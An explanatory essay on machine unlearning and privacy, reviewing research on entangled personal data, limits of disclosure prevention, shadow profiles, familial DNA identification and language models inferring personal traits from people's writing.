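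Much of this damage is unnecessary, however. A family rule can produce a fact about Camila only if at least one of its premises mentions her. So if the developer deletes every fact that mentions her, nobody can use these rules to deduce anything about her from the rest. In EDU-RELAT, each family fact names two people, so the average person appears in eight of them. Including the three biographical facts, forgetting a whole person takes about 11 deletions, compared with the roughly 160 facts that gradient ascent lost for a single target. The developer can keep the facts about Xavier's job, birthplace and son, but not the one about his marriage to Camila, because it is also about her.

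When a fact describes two people, it isn't obvious which of them should decide about it. Cormack (2023), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, calls such information "entangled" personal data. He cites *Nowak*, a 2017 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, even though they were also information about the examiner. A fact can therefore belong to two people, and Cormack recommends examining both people's interests together and looking for limits that suit both. One of his examples is a German court's decision to allow a website where pupils rated their teachers. A teacher could strike out any individual rating, and the site could go on using the others. This gave teachers some control over what others said about them without silencing everybody. But it worked because each rating was a small part of a larger score,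 and a marriage can't be divided into parts that one spouse could remove separately.

Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, discuss a harder case. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the news online. His identical twin, Carl, has known for years and told nobody, because anyone who learns about one twin also learns about the other. Both appeal to privacy, Peter to share his own information and Carl to keep his from strangers. They leave the twins' own dispute open, since it may be a special case, but argue against a general duty to keep quiet about oneself for the sake of others. What a listener can infer depends on what he already knows and how well he reasons. The speaker usually can't tell, so it would be unfair to blame him for a mistake he had no way of avoiding.

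This is a good argument for letting Luka talk about his childhood, even though doing so reveals Ana's home town, but it is a weaker defence for the developer. Munch and Mainz accept that the owner of an anonymized database should guard against people working out who is in it, because professionals know about that risk and can reduce it. A developer is in a similar position, since it can question its own model and check what can be inferred from the answers. Luka could be free to publish his story while the developer still had a duty to stop its model from connecting the story with Ana.

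Supporters of deep unlearning also reply that removing a few well-chosen facts may be enough. If Ana wants the model to forget only her home town, the developer can leave Luka's childhood alone and remove the fact that he is her brother. This breaks the route and removes only one fact about him, which is also a fact about her. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of choice by searching for a minimal set of facts whose removal breaks every route it can find. *GONE* (2026) tests whether methods can break chains of facts without damaging unrelated knowledge.

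Deleting one premise hides a fact only from people who don't already know that premise. Ana's colleague, for example, may know that Luka is her brother. If he asks the model where Luka grew up, he can infer her home town, even though the model fully meets the definition of deep unlearning. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete where Luka grew up, which is a fact about Luka alone. Similarly, Camila's neighbours know her husband and Wyatt's teachers know his father, so a developer that wanted to keep the target fact from all of them would have to delete both premises. The more a questioner already knows, the more the developer has to delete about people other than the one who requested deletion.

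## The view that no useful model can fully forget a person

A developer can't find out what every questioner already knows about Ana. To guard against all of them, it would have to delete so many facts about her family, her town and her profession that the model could answer hardly any questions. Sceptics conclude that no useful model can fully forget a person. Their argument comes from work on official statistics, decades before large language models.

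### A height that nobody recorded

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined a published statistic as disclosing something about a person if it lets anyone determine a fact about her more accurately than they could without it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) quotes this definition. If a database never disclosed anything in this sense, nobody could use it to learn anything about Ana that they couldn't have learned elsewhere. Preventing all such disclosure is more demanding than deep unlearning, which considers only the facts inside the model, because Dalenius also counted what people can work out by combining a statistic with things they already know.

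In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) proved that useful data can't meet this standard. In her example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells him little until he looks up the average in the database and can work out her exact height.

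Gross doesn't have to be in the database for this to happen, because the average comes from other women. Even if her record is there, deleting it barely changes the average. In a database of 10,000 Lithuanian women, removing one two inches below the average raises it by about five thousandths of a millimetre. The database would then meet the retraining standard perfectly, but anyone with the clue could still work out her height.

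Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, show that such a clue exists for practically any useful database and any real secret. By "useful" they mean that the database gives people answers they couldn't have predicted. Write $w$ for those answers and $y$ for the secret, both as strings of binary digits. An informant who knows both can distil from $w$ a string $r$ that is as long as the secret and looks random to anyone who doesn't know $w$. He then publishes his settings for this procedure, together with

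$$z = y \oplus r$$

The sign means that each digit of $r$ masks one digit of $y$. Someone who has only $z$ learns almost nothing, because every possible secret is about equally likely to have produced it. Someone who can also query the database obtains $w$, computes $r$ and removes the mask to recover $y$.

The same trick works with a single decimal digit. Suppose the secret is 3 and the database's answer ends in an unpredictable 8. The informant adds them, drops the tens and publishes 1. The 1 alone doesn't rule out any secret digit. Anyone who looks up the 8 knows that the sum must have been 11, so the secret is 3.

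For a secret of $\ell$ binary digits, access to the database raises the chance of learning it by at least

$$\Delta = 1 - (\gamma + \mu + \eta + 2^{-\ell})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that the data holds no such secret, $\mu$ is an upper limit on the chance of finding it from the database without the clue, and $\eta$ measures how far the procedure falls short of perfect randomness. If each of these is 0.01 and the secret has 20 digits, $\Delta$ is about 0.97. Adding noise doesn't prevent the attack if the answers stay roughly right, because the informant can choose a procedure that gives the same $r$ for slightly different answers.

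Encrypted messages avoid this problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. As Dwork points out, the user of a public database and the person who abuses it may be the same, so no key can separate them. The same is true of a language model that anyone can question. If a colleague reveals that Ana earns 10% less than the median payroll clerk in her country, anyone who hears this can work out her salary by asking the model for the median.

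Dwork responded by replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one, differential privacy. A harmful disclosure may still happen, but Ana could not have prevented it by withholding her data.

### One secret in many people's messages

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, add an argument based on how people use language. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and tells Charlie the news. If a developer removes all of Alice's messages from the training data, Bob's question and his message to Charlie still reveal the divorce. If the developer removes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the message to Charlie still reveals it.

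Differential privacy has the same gap, because a guarantee for Alice's records doesn't cover Bob's texts. The developer could extend the guarantee to everyone who mentions the divorce, but it weakens as the group grows. Brown and colleagues accept that the real leakage is often much smaller than the bound. But developers choose differential privacy for its guarantee, and it guarantees almost nothing about a widely shared secret.

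Brown and colleagues argue that a fact can still be secret even if many people mention it. They cite the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publishing anything. They also found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She didn't work at Enron, but her number ended up in a collection of emails that researchers use.

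Alice needs a model that would be nearly the same if nobody had mentioned her divorce. To build one, the developer would have to find every passage that reveals the divorce. In 2022 Brown and colleagues thought existing methods could not do this. Language models have since become much better at recognizing what a message implies, so a developer could probably find many more of these passages now. The developer would still miss some, because the background that makes a remark revealing may not appear in the text.

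### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that people use "unlearning" to mean two different things. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the model's weights, most reliably by retraining without that data. Suppression makes unwanted answers less likely, by adjusting the trained model or by putting a filter between it and the user. Under this distinction, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization are closer to suppression, because they make a text less probable without guaranteeing that its influence on the weights is gone.

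Removing a person's data and filtering a model's answers about them are not substitutes for each other. If Ana objects that she never agreed to the use of her posts, a filter on answers about her asthma doesn't address her complaint. Removing her posts may not change the answers either. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings of Mickey Mouse, but the model could still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs of him, from places such as Disney World.

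In their example about privacy, a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user then enters details such as the person's age and address and asks about her health. The model combines these details with patterns from the other records and reveals her condition. In Ana's case, a colleague might write that she runs, coughs on cold mornings and carries an inhaler. Any model that has learned about asthma from medical websites will suggest that she has it.

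Enlarging the forget set quickly becomes absurd, because the model loses far more than the intended target. To stop an image generator from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could remove everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue. To prevent guesses about Ana's asthma, the developer would have to remove much of what the model has learned about lungs.

### How removed knowledge returns

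Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain why removed knowledge can return through the prompt. In their toy example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still needs "cat" for other questions and "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger again as a big striped cat and ask about it. Better unlearning can't prevent this, because a model that had never encountered a tiger would respond in the same way.

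Shumailov and colleagues wrote about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, and explicitly left privacy aside. Bogen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the argument to personal data. The argument applies less well to people than to tigers, because general knowledge is enough to reconstruct a tiger from a description but doesn't imply that Ana got divorced. Somebody has to supply a fact about her, and a user who can do that already knows part of the answer.

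A system that searches the web can supply the fact itself. When a user asks about Ana, the system runs a search, copies passages from the results into the prompt and generates an answer from them. Shumailov and colleagues count such retrievable evidence as part of a model's knowledge. Even if the developer retrained the model without any text that mentions Ana, the system could find Luka's blog and report her divorce to a user who knew only her name. If it also found the newspaper profile, it could work out her home town.

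### Regulating outputs and uses instead

Brown and colleagues observe that people protect one another's secrets by judging whom they may tell, not by forgetting them. Sceptics therefore want rules about what a system outputs and what people do with it.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies for reasonable best efforts to control outputs. A company that had removed the specified training data and suppressed related answers would not face a massive fine if a similar answer still got through. In *Machine Unlearning: its nature, scope, and importance for a "delete culture"*, Floridi (2023) gives the principle behind this, that no law should require what can't be done. He hoped that unlearning would soon let people have their information removed from models, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that the techniques will improve much in the near future. In the meantime, developers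 can filter questions and answers, and some already block certain names.

Filters can't control what people do with an answer that gets through. Under Dwork's guarantee, an insurer who consults the database will treat Terry Gross about the same whether or not she is in it, but could still turn her down because of her height. Preventing that would take a law restricting what insurers may consider. Similarly, a rule against rejecting applicants for their health would protect Ana whether the recruiter learned about her asthma from her own post, heard about it from Luka or guessed. Bogen and colleagues also suggest acceptable-use policies and licences, which let developers set such conditions themselves.

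Rules about use have weaknesses too. A recruiter can ask a model about Ana in private and give her another reason for the rejection. And a ban on discrimination doesn't stop a neighbour from asking about her divorce out of curiosity.

Some information also calls for collective rules, because it concerns several people. Brown and colleagues think that everyone who shares a secret would have to consent before a developer could train on it. Applied to families, this would give Ana a veto over her brother's story, which defenders of the narrow view want to avoid. The people around Ana also have an interest in what happens when her data is deleted, since Cohen, Kohen and colleagues showed that deleting one person's data can expose others. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request from Ana to remove pictures of her should also cover family photographs, or pictures in which she is only in the background.

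Brown and colleagues' main proposal, which is simpler, is that developers train public models only on text that people intended for the public, and adapt them to private messages only for the user who holds those messages. This would keep Bob's texts to Charlie out of a public model. It would do less to protect Ana, who never intended the public to know about her divorce, because Luka wrote about it on a blog that he meant anyone to read. Brown and colleagues recognize that people sometimes publish a text to expose somebody else, so the author's intention can't be the only one that matters. But if everyone mentioned in a text had to intend its publication, developers could use very little writing about people.

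### Is partial forgetting worth having?

Dwork and Naor warn against concluding too much from their proof that a suitable clue exists. They call the adversary who holds the clue "arguably contrived" and don't think anyone should give up on limiting disclosure. Few people who ask about Ana know how her salary compares with the median. Researchers have to measure how often outsiders hold useful clues, as they do in studies of what people's contacts reveal about them.

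Removing information from a model also matters when the original page has disappeared from the web. If Luka takes down his post about the divorce, a search may no longer find it, but a model trained on it may still repeat it, and no change to the search results could prevent that. Brown and colleagues compare such a model to an archive.

Other critics deny that a guess about Ana based on general patterns is a memory of her. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that he has an elevated risk. Researchers discovered the link before he was born, so the discovery can't have violated his privacy. The paper says that to conclude otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack."

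Bun and colleagues were responding to a study that predicted people's ethnicity from their names and addresses and checked the results against 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and the study concluded that differential privacy might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues thought it had worked as intended, because the predictions describe how names and places relate to ethnicity, and the prediction for a person can change when she moves.

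Some writers on official statistics make the same point about Dalenius's standard. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that comparing what people know before and after a publication treats every discovery as a privacy violation. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) adds that statistical agencies exist to support inferences about society, only some of which should count as disclosures. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) reports a stronger view from Frank McSherry, who helped define differential privacy. He suggests that people may be entitled to privacy only for data they own, not for data about them, and he calls protection from all inference "forgettability", with the EU's right to be forgotten in mind.

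Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, answer that accurate reasoning from other people's records can disclose something private. If the recruiter rejects Ana because of a correct guess, she is as badly off as if the recruiter had known. But her complaint is then about the recruiter's decision, which no deletion from the model would have prevented.

The distinction between patterns and memories also fits only some of what a model can output about Ana. A guess that she is a woman would be the same for any stranger with her name, so it is hard to call it a memory of her. But the model can report her divorce only if somebody wrote about her. Her home town falls in between, because inferring it takes both the general pattern that siblings usually grow up together and a connection between her and Luka. A developer could remove that connection.

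Many sceptics prefer suppression, but it leaves the data in the model. Floridi notes that blocking information is cheap and flexible but easy to reverse, and that a determined person can get round it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. A filter may also need a record of what it must hide, so the developer might have to store the fact that Ana has asthma in order to block it. Facebook once faced this problem with intimate images shared without consent. It asked the victims to upload the pictures so that it could recognize and remove copies.

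Shumailov and colleagues warn that even a refusal can reveal information. If a system discusses the health of every member of the running club except Ana, a user may guess that there is something to hide.

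## How much other people's data reveals about someone

Dwork and Naor's informant, who publishes a clue to exactly one secret, exists only in their proof, but almost everyone has a brother, colleague or friend who shares things online. Researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how much such people reveal about those they know. The best-known result came in 2019, when the University of Vermont announced that the posts of a person's friends provide about 95% of the "potential predictive accuracy" for her future activities, even if she has left the platform or never joined it. This is a much narrower finding than that friends reveal 95% of what there is to know about someone, which would mean that Ana would gain almost nothing by having her own posts removed from a model.

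### Guessing the next word

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, arrived at the figure by studying 927 Twitter users who wrote in English and had between 50 and 500 followers, which excluded celebrities and many inactive accounts. They also collected the posts of the 15 accounts each person mentioned most often, for a total of 30.9 million posts. They wanted to know how well these contacts' earlier posts predict the person's next word.

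They started with the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a person's next word given everything that person wrote before. An entropy rate of $h$ bits is equivalent to a choice among $2^h$ equally likely words. The typical user had a rate of about 6.6 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 97 words, out of a vocabulary of around 5,000.

The researchers estimated the rate from how often people repeat themselves. Suppose a person has written $N$ words. For each position $i$, let $\Lambda_i$ be the length of the shortest run of words starting there that she has not written before. Then

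$$\hat{h} = \frac{N \log_2 N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Lambda_i}$$

If Ana once wrote "good morning runners" and now writes "good morning everyone", the shortest new run starting at "good" is three words long, so $\Lambda_i$ is 3. Long runs mean repetitive text and a low entropy rate.

The cross-entropy replaces the person's own past with a contact's. For a person $A$ and a contact $B$, it is

$$\hat{h}_{\times}(A \mid B) = \frac{N_A \log_2 N_B}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_A} \Lambda_i(A \mid B)}$$

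where $\Lambda_i(A \mid B)$ is the length of the shortest run in $A$'s text that $B$ had not already posted. With several contacts, the researchers used the longest match that any of them provided.

Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If a person uses $V$ different words, the best possible guesser is right with a probability of at most $\Pi$, where

$$h = H(\Pi) + (1 - \Pi)\log_2(V - 1)$$

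Here $H(\Pi) = -\Pi\log_2\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The rest of the formula covers wrong guesses, when the word could be any of the other $V - 1$. For 6.6 bits and 5,000 words, $\Pi$ is about 0.54, because $H(\Pi)$ is then about 0.99 bits and the rest is about 5.6 bits. So no method could correctly guess more than about 54% of this person's words from her own past.

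A single contact was usually a poorer guide than the person's own past. The limits ranged from 0 to 60% for the account that a person mentioned most, compared with 40% to 70% for the person's own past. But eight or nine contacts together matched the person's own past, and the limit was still rising at 15 contacts. The researchers extended the trend with a curve that levels off and estimated a limit of 60.8% for an unlimited number of contacts. Adding the person's own past raised it to 64.0%. The widely cited 95% is 60.8% divided by 64.0%.

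### Comparing friends with strangers

Anyone who knows English can guess some of a stranger's words, so the ratio needs a baseline. Bagrow and colleagues ran two controls. One gave each person somebody else's contacts. The other replaced each contact's posts with random English posts from the same hour, to allow for everybody discussing the same news. Both controls levelled off at 51.2%. Unrelated people's posts therefore give 80% of the 64.0% limit, and almost match the 53% average for a person's own past posts.

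Above that baseline, contacts and the person's own posts together add 12.8 percentage points. Contacts alone add 9.6 points, or 75% of the gain, though the margins of error on the two limits allow anything from about 62% to 91%. Contacts provide information about a person beyond common phrases and the day's news, but her own posts probably add a good deal more than the 5% that the headline suggests.

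Little of this information may be the kind that people ask developers to erase. A typical user had written about 27,000 words, and at 6.6 bits per word, a sequence of her words stops matching earlier text after 2.2 words on average. The estimate is therefore mostly based on very short phrases. A guesser could score well by completing phrases like "thank you so much" without ever guessing "asthma".

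Bagrow and colleagues suggest that someone could build a profile from such predictions, for example by comparing how likely a person is to write one thing or another about a political party. The university went further and said a company could in theory learn a person's party, favourite products and religious commitments from their friends. The study did not try to predict any of these.

The information in contacts' posts is also shorter-lived. When the researchers ignored the last four hours of posts before each word, predictability from the person's own posts fell by 1.4%, and predictability from her contacts' posts fell by 0.8%. Ignoring the rest of the previous day lowered predictability by another 0.4% for her own posts but only 0.1% for her contacts'. The researchers concluded that the contacts' posts held less long-term information about her, which would include facts like a divorce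 or a home town.

All of these percentages are also upper limits. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Predictability of Complex Systems* that predictability is the highest accuracy any method could reach, and that existing algorithms may fall well short of it.

The claim about people who leave or never join is an extrapolation, because all 927 people studied had used Twitter for at least a year. The researchers also identified each person's contacts from that person's own mentions of them, which a platform wouldn't have for someone who never joined. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that friends may write differently after a person leaves, and that the information they provide can become outdated. *Privacy Shadow* (2020) proposes measuring how long a person's traits remain predictable after she was last seen in a network, and finds distinct patterns in three real data sets.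 Nobody seems to have repeated the Twitter experiment since 2019, with active users or people who left.

### Shadow profiles

Other researchers have tried to predict particular facts about people. A shadow profile describes someone who doesn't use a service, based on data its users supplied. The idea drew attention in 2013, when a bug revealed that Facebook had been collecting email addresses and phone numbers from users' contact lists. According to Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer's *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), Facebook officials replied that this didn't breach privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily. Defenders of the narrow view of forgetting make a similar argument about Luka's blog.

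Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, asked whether a platform could work out which non-members know each other. Nobody has data on friendships among non-members, so they took the Facebook networks of five US universities and simulated a platform that only some of the students had joined, with some members uploading their address books. A classifier then predicted whether two non-members who knew the same member also knew each other. It used only the pattern of links around them, such as how many members they both knew and how closely those members were connected.

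The researchers trained the classifier on four universities and tested it on the fifth. It did considerably better than guessing, and generally improved as more students joined or shared their contacts. It did poorly on Caltech, whose network was the smallest and differed most from the others. Such a link could connect Ana with Luka, but would not show that he is her brother.

Sarigol and colleagues tested a more sensitive fact, using 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a social network that the Internet Archive copied before the network closed. They sorted users who had stated a romantic interest into six groups, by their own gender and the gender or genders that interested them. They hid some users' answers and tried to recover them from the profiles of people up to three steps away in the network. They scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guesses no better than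 chance and 1 for perfect ones.

As more users disclosed their orientation, the orientation of the rest became easier to predict, but the size of the effect varied widely between groups. On the fitted trend, going from no disclosure to full disclosure would raise kappa by 0.24 for gay men and only 0.02 for straight men. When the classifier labeled someone a lesbian woman, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2% to 4% of the lesbian women, who made up 2% of the sample.

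The researchers then turned to non-users. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could reconstruct a time when only some of them had accounts and treat the others as names in contact lists. When 60% of the people had accounts and 90% of those shared their contacts, the classifier put 52% of the non-users who had a friend on the site into the right group. Calling everybody a straight man would have been almost as accurate, because straight men made up 47% of the people who had stated an interest.

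Friends' data made more difference for some of the smaller groups. Gay men were about 4% of the sample. If about a tenth of a gay male non-user's friends were gay men, the classifier identified him about 9% of the time. The rate rose clearly when the share was between 20% and 50%. For lesbian non-users, the growth of the network made no measurable difference.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, extended this kind of historical test to relationship status and again found that users' data predicted facts about non-users. Network size and users' willingness to share their contacts reinforced each other, so a shared contact list was more useful to the platform when more people had already joined. Garcia pointed out in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that platforms could build such profiles, but that this doesn't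 mean they do.

Friendster had closed, so Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) studied Twitter, which was still active, in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*. For each of 1,017 sampled users, they looked only at contacts who had joined before that user and had used Twitter's phone app, which they took as a sign that the contacts had shared their address books. They predicted that each user lived in the city where most of these contacts lived. They were right 32% of the time, and the median error was 68.7 kilometres.

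Guesses based on random users had a median error of 6,308.9 kilometres, but this is a weak baseline because random users could live anywhere in the world. Methods that also use a person's own data are a better comparison, and they typically miss by 28 to 57 kilometres. Guesses based on contacts who joined earlier were not much worse. These contacts were far less useful for predicting what people wrote in their short Twitter biographies. Those predictions were no better than chance overall, and improved on it only for people with more contacts than average.

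A company can sometimes get a person's data directly from their friends instead of inferring it. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* models the app that the British company Cambridge Analytica used to collect data about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. In the model, 270,000 installations would have exposed 68 million US profiles, about 250 per installation. Facebook later reported 70.6 million.

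### Why friends give people away

Most of these predictions work because friends tend to be alike, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. How alike they are depends on the trait. *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks* (2016) reports how often two users of a social network belonged to the same group:

| Pair of users | Same university | Same occupation | Same region |
|---|---|---|---|
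| Follow each other | 13.5% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| One follows the other | 7.5% | 46.8% | 38.1% |
| Not connected | 1.8% | 28.7% | 24.0% |

People who follow each other are more than seven times as likely as unconnected people to share a university, but more than 86% of them don't. One friend's university is therefore a poor guess at someone's own, though the guess improves if several friends share it. People who follow each other share an occupation much more often than a university, but a good part of that is coincidence, because even unconnected people have the same occupation 29% of the time.

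Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, found that students in Facebook networks at 97 US colleges had only a slight preference for friends of their own gender, so predicting a student's gender from their friends worked poorly. Predictions based on friends of friends were considerably better, because some people strongly prefer friends of one gender, whatever their own. If nearly all of a man's friends are women, a friend of his whose gender is unknown is probably a woman too. His other friends, who are her friends of friends, are a better guide to her gender than he is.

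This makes it harder for people to protect themselves by choosing their contacts carefully. A person can see what her friend has disclosed, but the friend's other friends, whom she has never met, may expose her. Sarigol and colleagues found something similar on Friendster, where non-users were easier to classify if their friends were well connected.

An attacker can act on only the predictions most likely to be right. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, predicted where people had lived using data from 1.1 million users of Google+, a former social network. They were right for 57% of the people they targeted, and for more than 90% of the half whose predictions had the highest confidence. An average accuracy can therefore hide a large group of people whose traits are easy to infer.

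Their method combined data about friends with the targets' own behaviour, such as the apps and books they had reviewed. Its predictions were over 20% more precise than earlier methods that relied on friends. This is a reason to remove a person's own records, even though friends' data remains. Hiding a person's list of friends helps less, because an attacker can rebuild part of it from the friends' public lists.

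### Identification through relatives' DNA

An anonymous DNA sample can lead to its owner through relatives who have taken a consumer ancestry test. Relatives inherit matching stretches of DNA from their common ancestors, and a database can detect these even between many third cousins, who share great-great-grandparents. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.28 million customers to estimate that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative.

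*Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), an earlier version of the study, calculates that a DNA match to a third cousin leaves an investigator with about 850 possible people. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles reduces them to 369, and also knowing her age to within ten years reduces them to 33. Adding her sex leaves 16 or 17. If the investigator knows her exact year of birth as well as her sex and rough location, only one or two remain.

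The FBI identified the Golden State Killer by uploading a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a public genealogy site with about a million profiles, and finding a distant cousin. Five genealogists then took four months to trace the killer through that cousin. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes how researchers also matched an anonymous woman from a scientific study to relatives on GEDmatch and worked out her surname.

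That review still describes the method as a growing threat, because a database covering only 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of nearly everybody in it. For Americans of European descent, about 3 million profiles would be enough, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. People who have never taken a test can't withdraw from such a database. However, the investigator needs a sample of the person's own DNA, and the relatives' profiles only help to identify whose it is.

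Relatives' DNA can also reveal something about a person who has left no sample. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) predicted people's genetic variants from those of a sibling. Their predictions were right 91.9% of the time at positions where the tested sibling had two copies of the common variant and the rarer variant made up at most 20% of copies in the population.

As with the strangers on Twitter, much of this accuracy has nothing to do with the family. If the rarer variant accounts for 10% of copies, about 81% of all people have two copies of the common one. Knowing that someone's sibling has two copies raises the chance that they do too to about 90%.

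### From a platform's records to a language model

These studies measure what somebody can infer from records such as a platform's list of who contacts whom or a database of DNA profiles, and none of them tests a language model's weights. A language model may have been trained on only some of the relevant text and retained only part of that. It also has no contact list to use. In these respects, the figures probably overstate what a model could infer about a private person from her friends' data.

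In another respect, these studies understate how much other people's data reveals. Their classifiers predicted home cities and sexual orientation from what friends had disclosed about themselves, and ignored anything those friends had written about the person. Such writing can state a fact outright rather than just make it more likely, as Luka's blog does with Ana's divorce.

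## What language models infer about people from indirect evidence

A language model can use what people write, which the Friendster and Twitter classifiers did not use. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about an intersection where "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane. GPT-4 used the fact that drivers make them mainly in Melbourne to infer that the writer came from there.

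The model finds a clue in the text, combines it with general knowledge of places and habits, and ranks the possible answers. It doesn't explicitly calculate probabilities, but the logic is that of Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr[t \mid c] \propto \Pr[t]\,\Pr[c \mid t]$$

Here $t$ is a possible value of the trait and $c$ is the set of clues. $\Pr[t]$ is the base rate, the share of people with that trait, and $\Pr[c \mid t]$ is the chance that such a person would write those clues. Suppose one forum user in 1,000 lives in Melbourne, and users there are 5,000 times as likely as others to mention hook turns. The clue changes the odds from 1 to 999 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Guessing Melbourne for everybody would be right only 0.1% of the time. For a trait like sex, a blind guess is right about half the time, so a model could be 83% accurate while getting much less information from the text than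 in the Melbourne example.

### What people's own posts reveal

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine models for their three best guesses at each. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%).

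These percentages cover only traits that a human reader had already inferred and felt at least "quite certain" about. There were 1,066 of these, out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy therefore may not hold for Reddit users in general. The researchers' answers were also inferences, so a model and a reader could make the same mistake.

GPT-4 identified users' locations correctly 86.2% of the time. Always guessing the most common location would do far worse, because the question was open-ended and no single place is home to more than a small share of users. The figure for sex is harder to interpret, because always guessing "male" would also score well if nearly all the labelled users were men. A separate test used equal numbers of men and women on Twitter. GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 1,715 out of 1,900 users (90%) from their tweets,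 compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Deleting the obvious details only partly prevents these inferences. After a commercial tool had removed names, places, dates and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right. Its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the traits that people had found easiest to infer, but by less than 8 on the hardest, where the clue was more likely to be a turn of phrase or a local custom.

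Larger models tend to be better at this. On the Reddit profiles, Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found the same general trend within model families, but not between them. For example, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters did better than Qwen 3 with 14 billion.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had a better source of correct answers, because the 208 Reddit users in one of its tests had stated their age and sex on their profiles. The researchers filtered out comments that gave the answer away. A plain request to GPT-4o then succeeded 92.1% of the time, although it failed completely for seven users whose histories were too long. The researchers' own method, which traces each guess to particular posts, succeeded 84.6% of the time. An age range counted as a success if it included the true age, so these results are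 hard to compare with a base rate.

The tracing showed that a typical guess relied on about 3% of a person's posts. From those posts alone, GPT-4o could recover the trait 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts chosen at random. The 7.5% isn't a base rate, since guessing sex by coin toss would be right more often. The model presumably gave no usable answer in most cases. Still, the gap suggests that a few revealing posts provide much of the information behind a guess.

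Ordinary talk reveals less. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models podcast transcripts and asked whether two speakers were the same person, or had the same sex, age group or accent. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. With about 200 words from one speaker and a longer sample from another episode, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 25% to 29% on whether the speakers were the same person. Its error rate on whether they had the same sex was 38% in one of the two podcast collections, and models did little better than chance on age. The speakers hadn't been chosen for talking about themselves, though comparing two speakers may also be harder than naming one speaker's sex.

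Models make claims about people even when they have almost no evidence. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked for things like a dating profile, a birthday present or a description of the person's apartment. On average, 41.6% of the claims went beyond the evidence. About a quarter of these were stereotypes, such as assumptions based on a person's occupation, and the rest had no basis. Some tasks invited invention, and the rate was 27% for the present but 59% for the apartment. A claim counted as unsupported even if it happened to be true. Still, a model given only the facts that Ana is a payroll clerk and that she runs might tell someone that she lives alone, a claim with no source for her to have erased.

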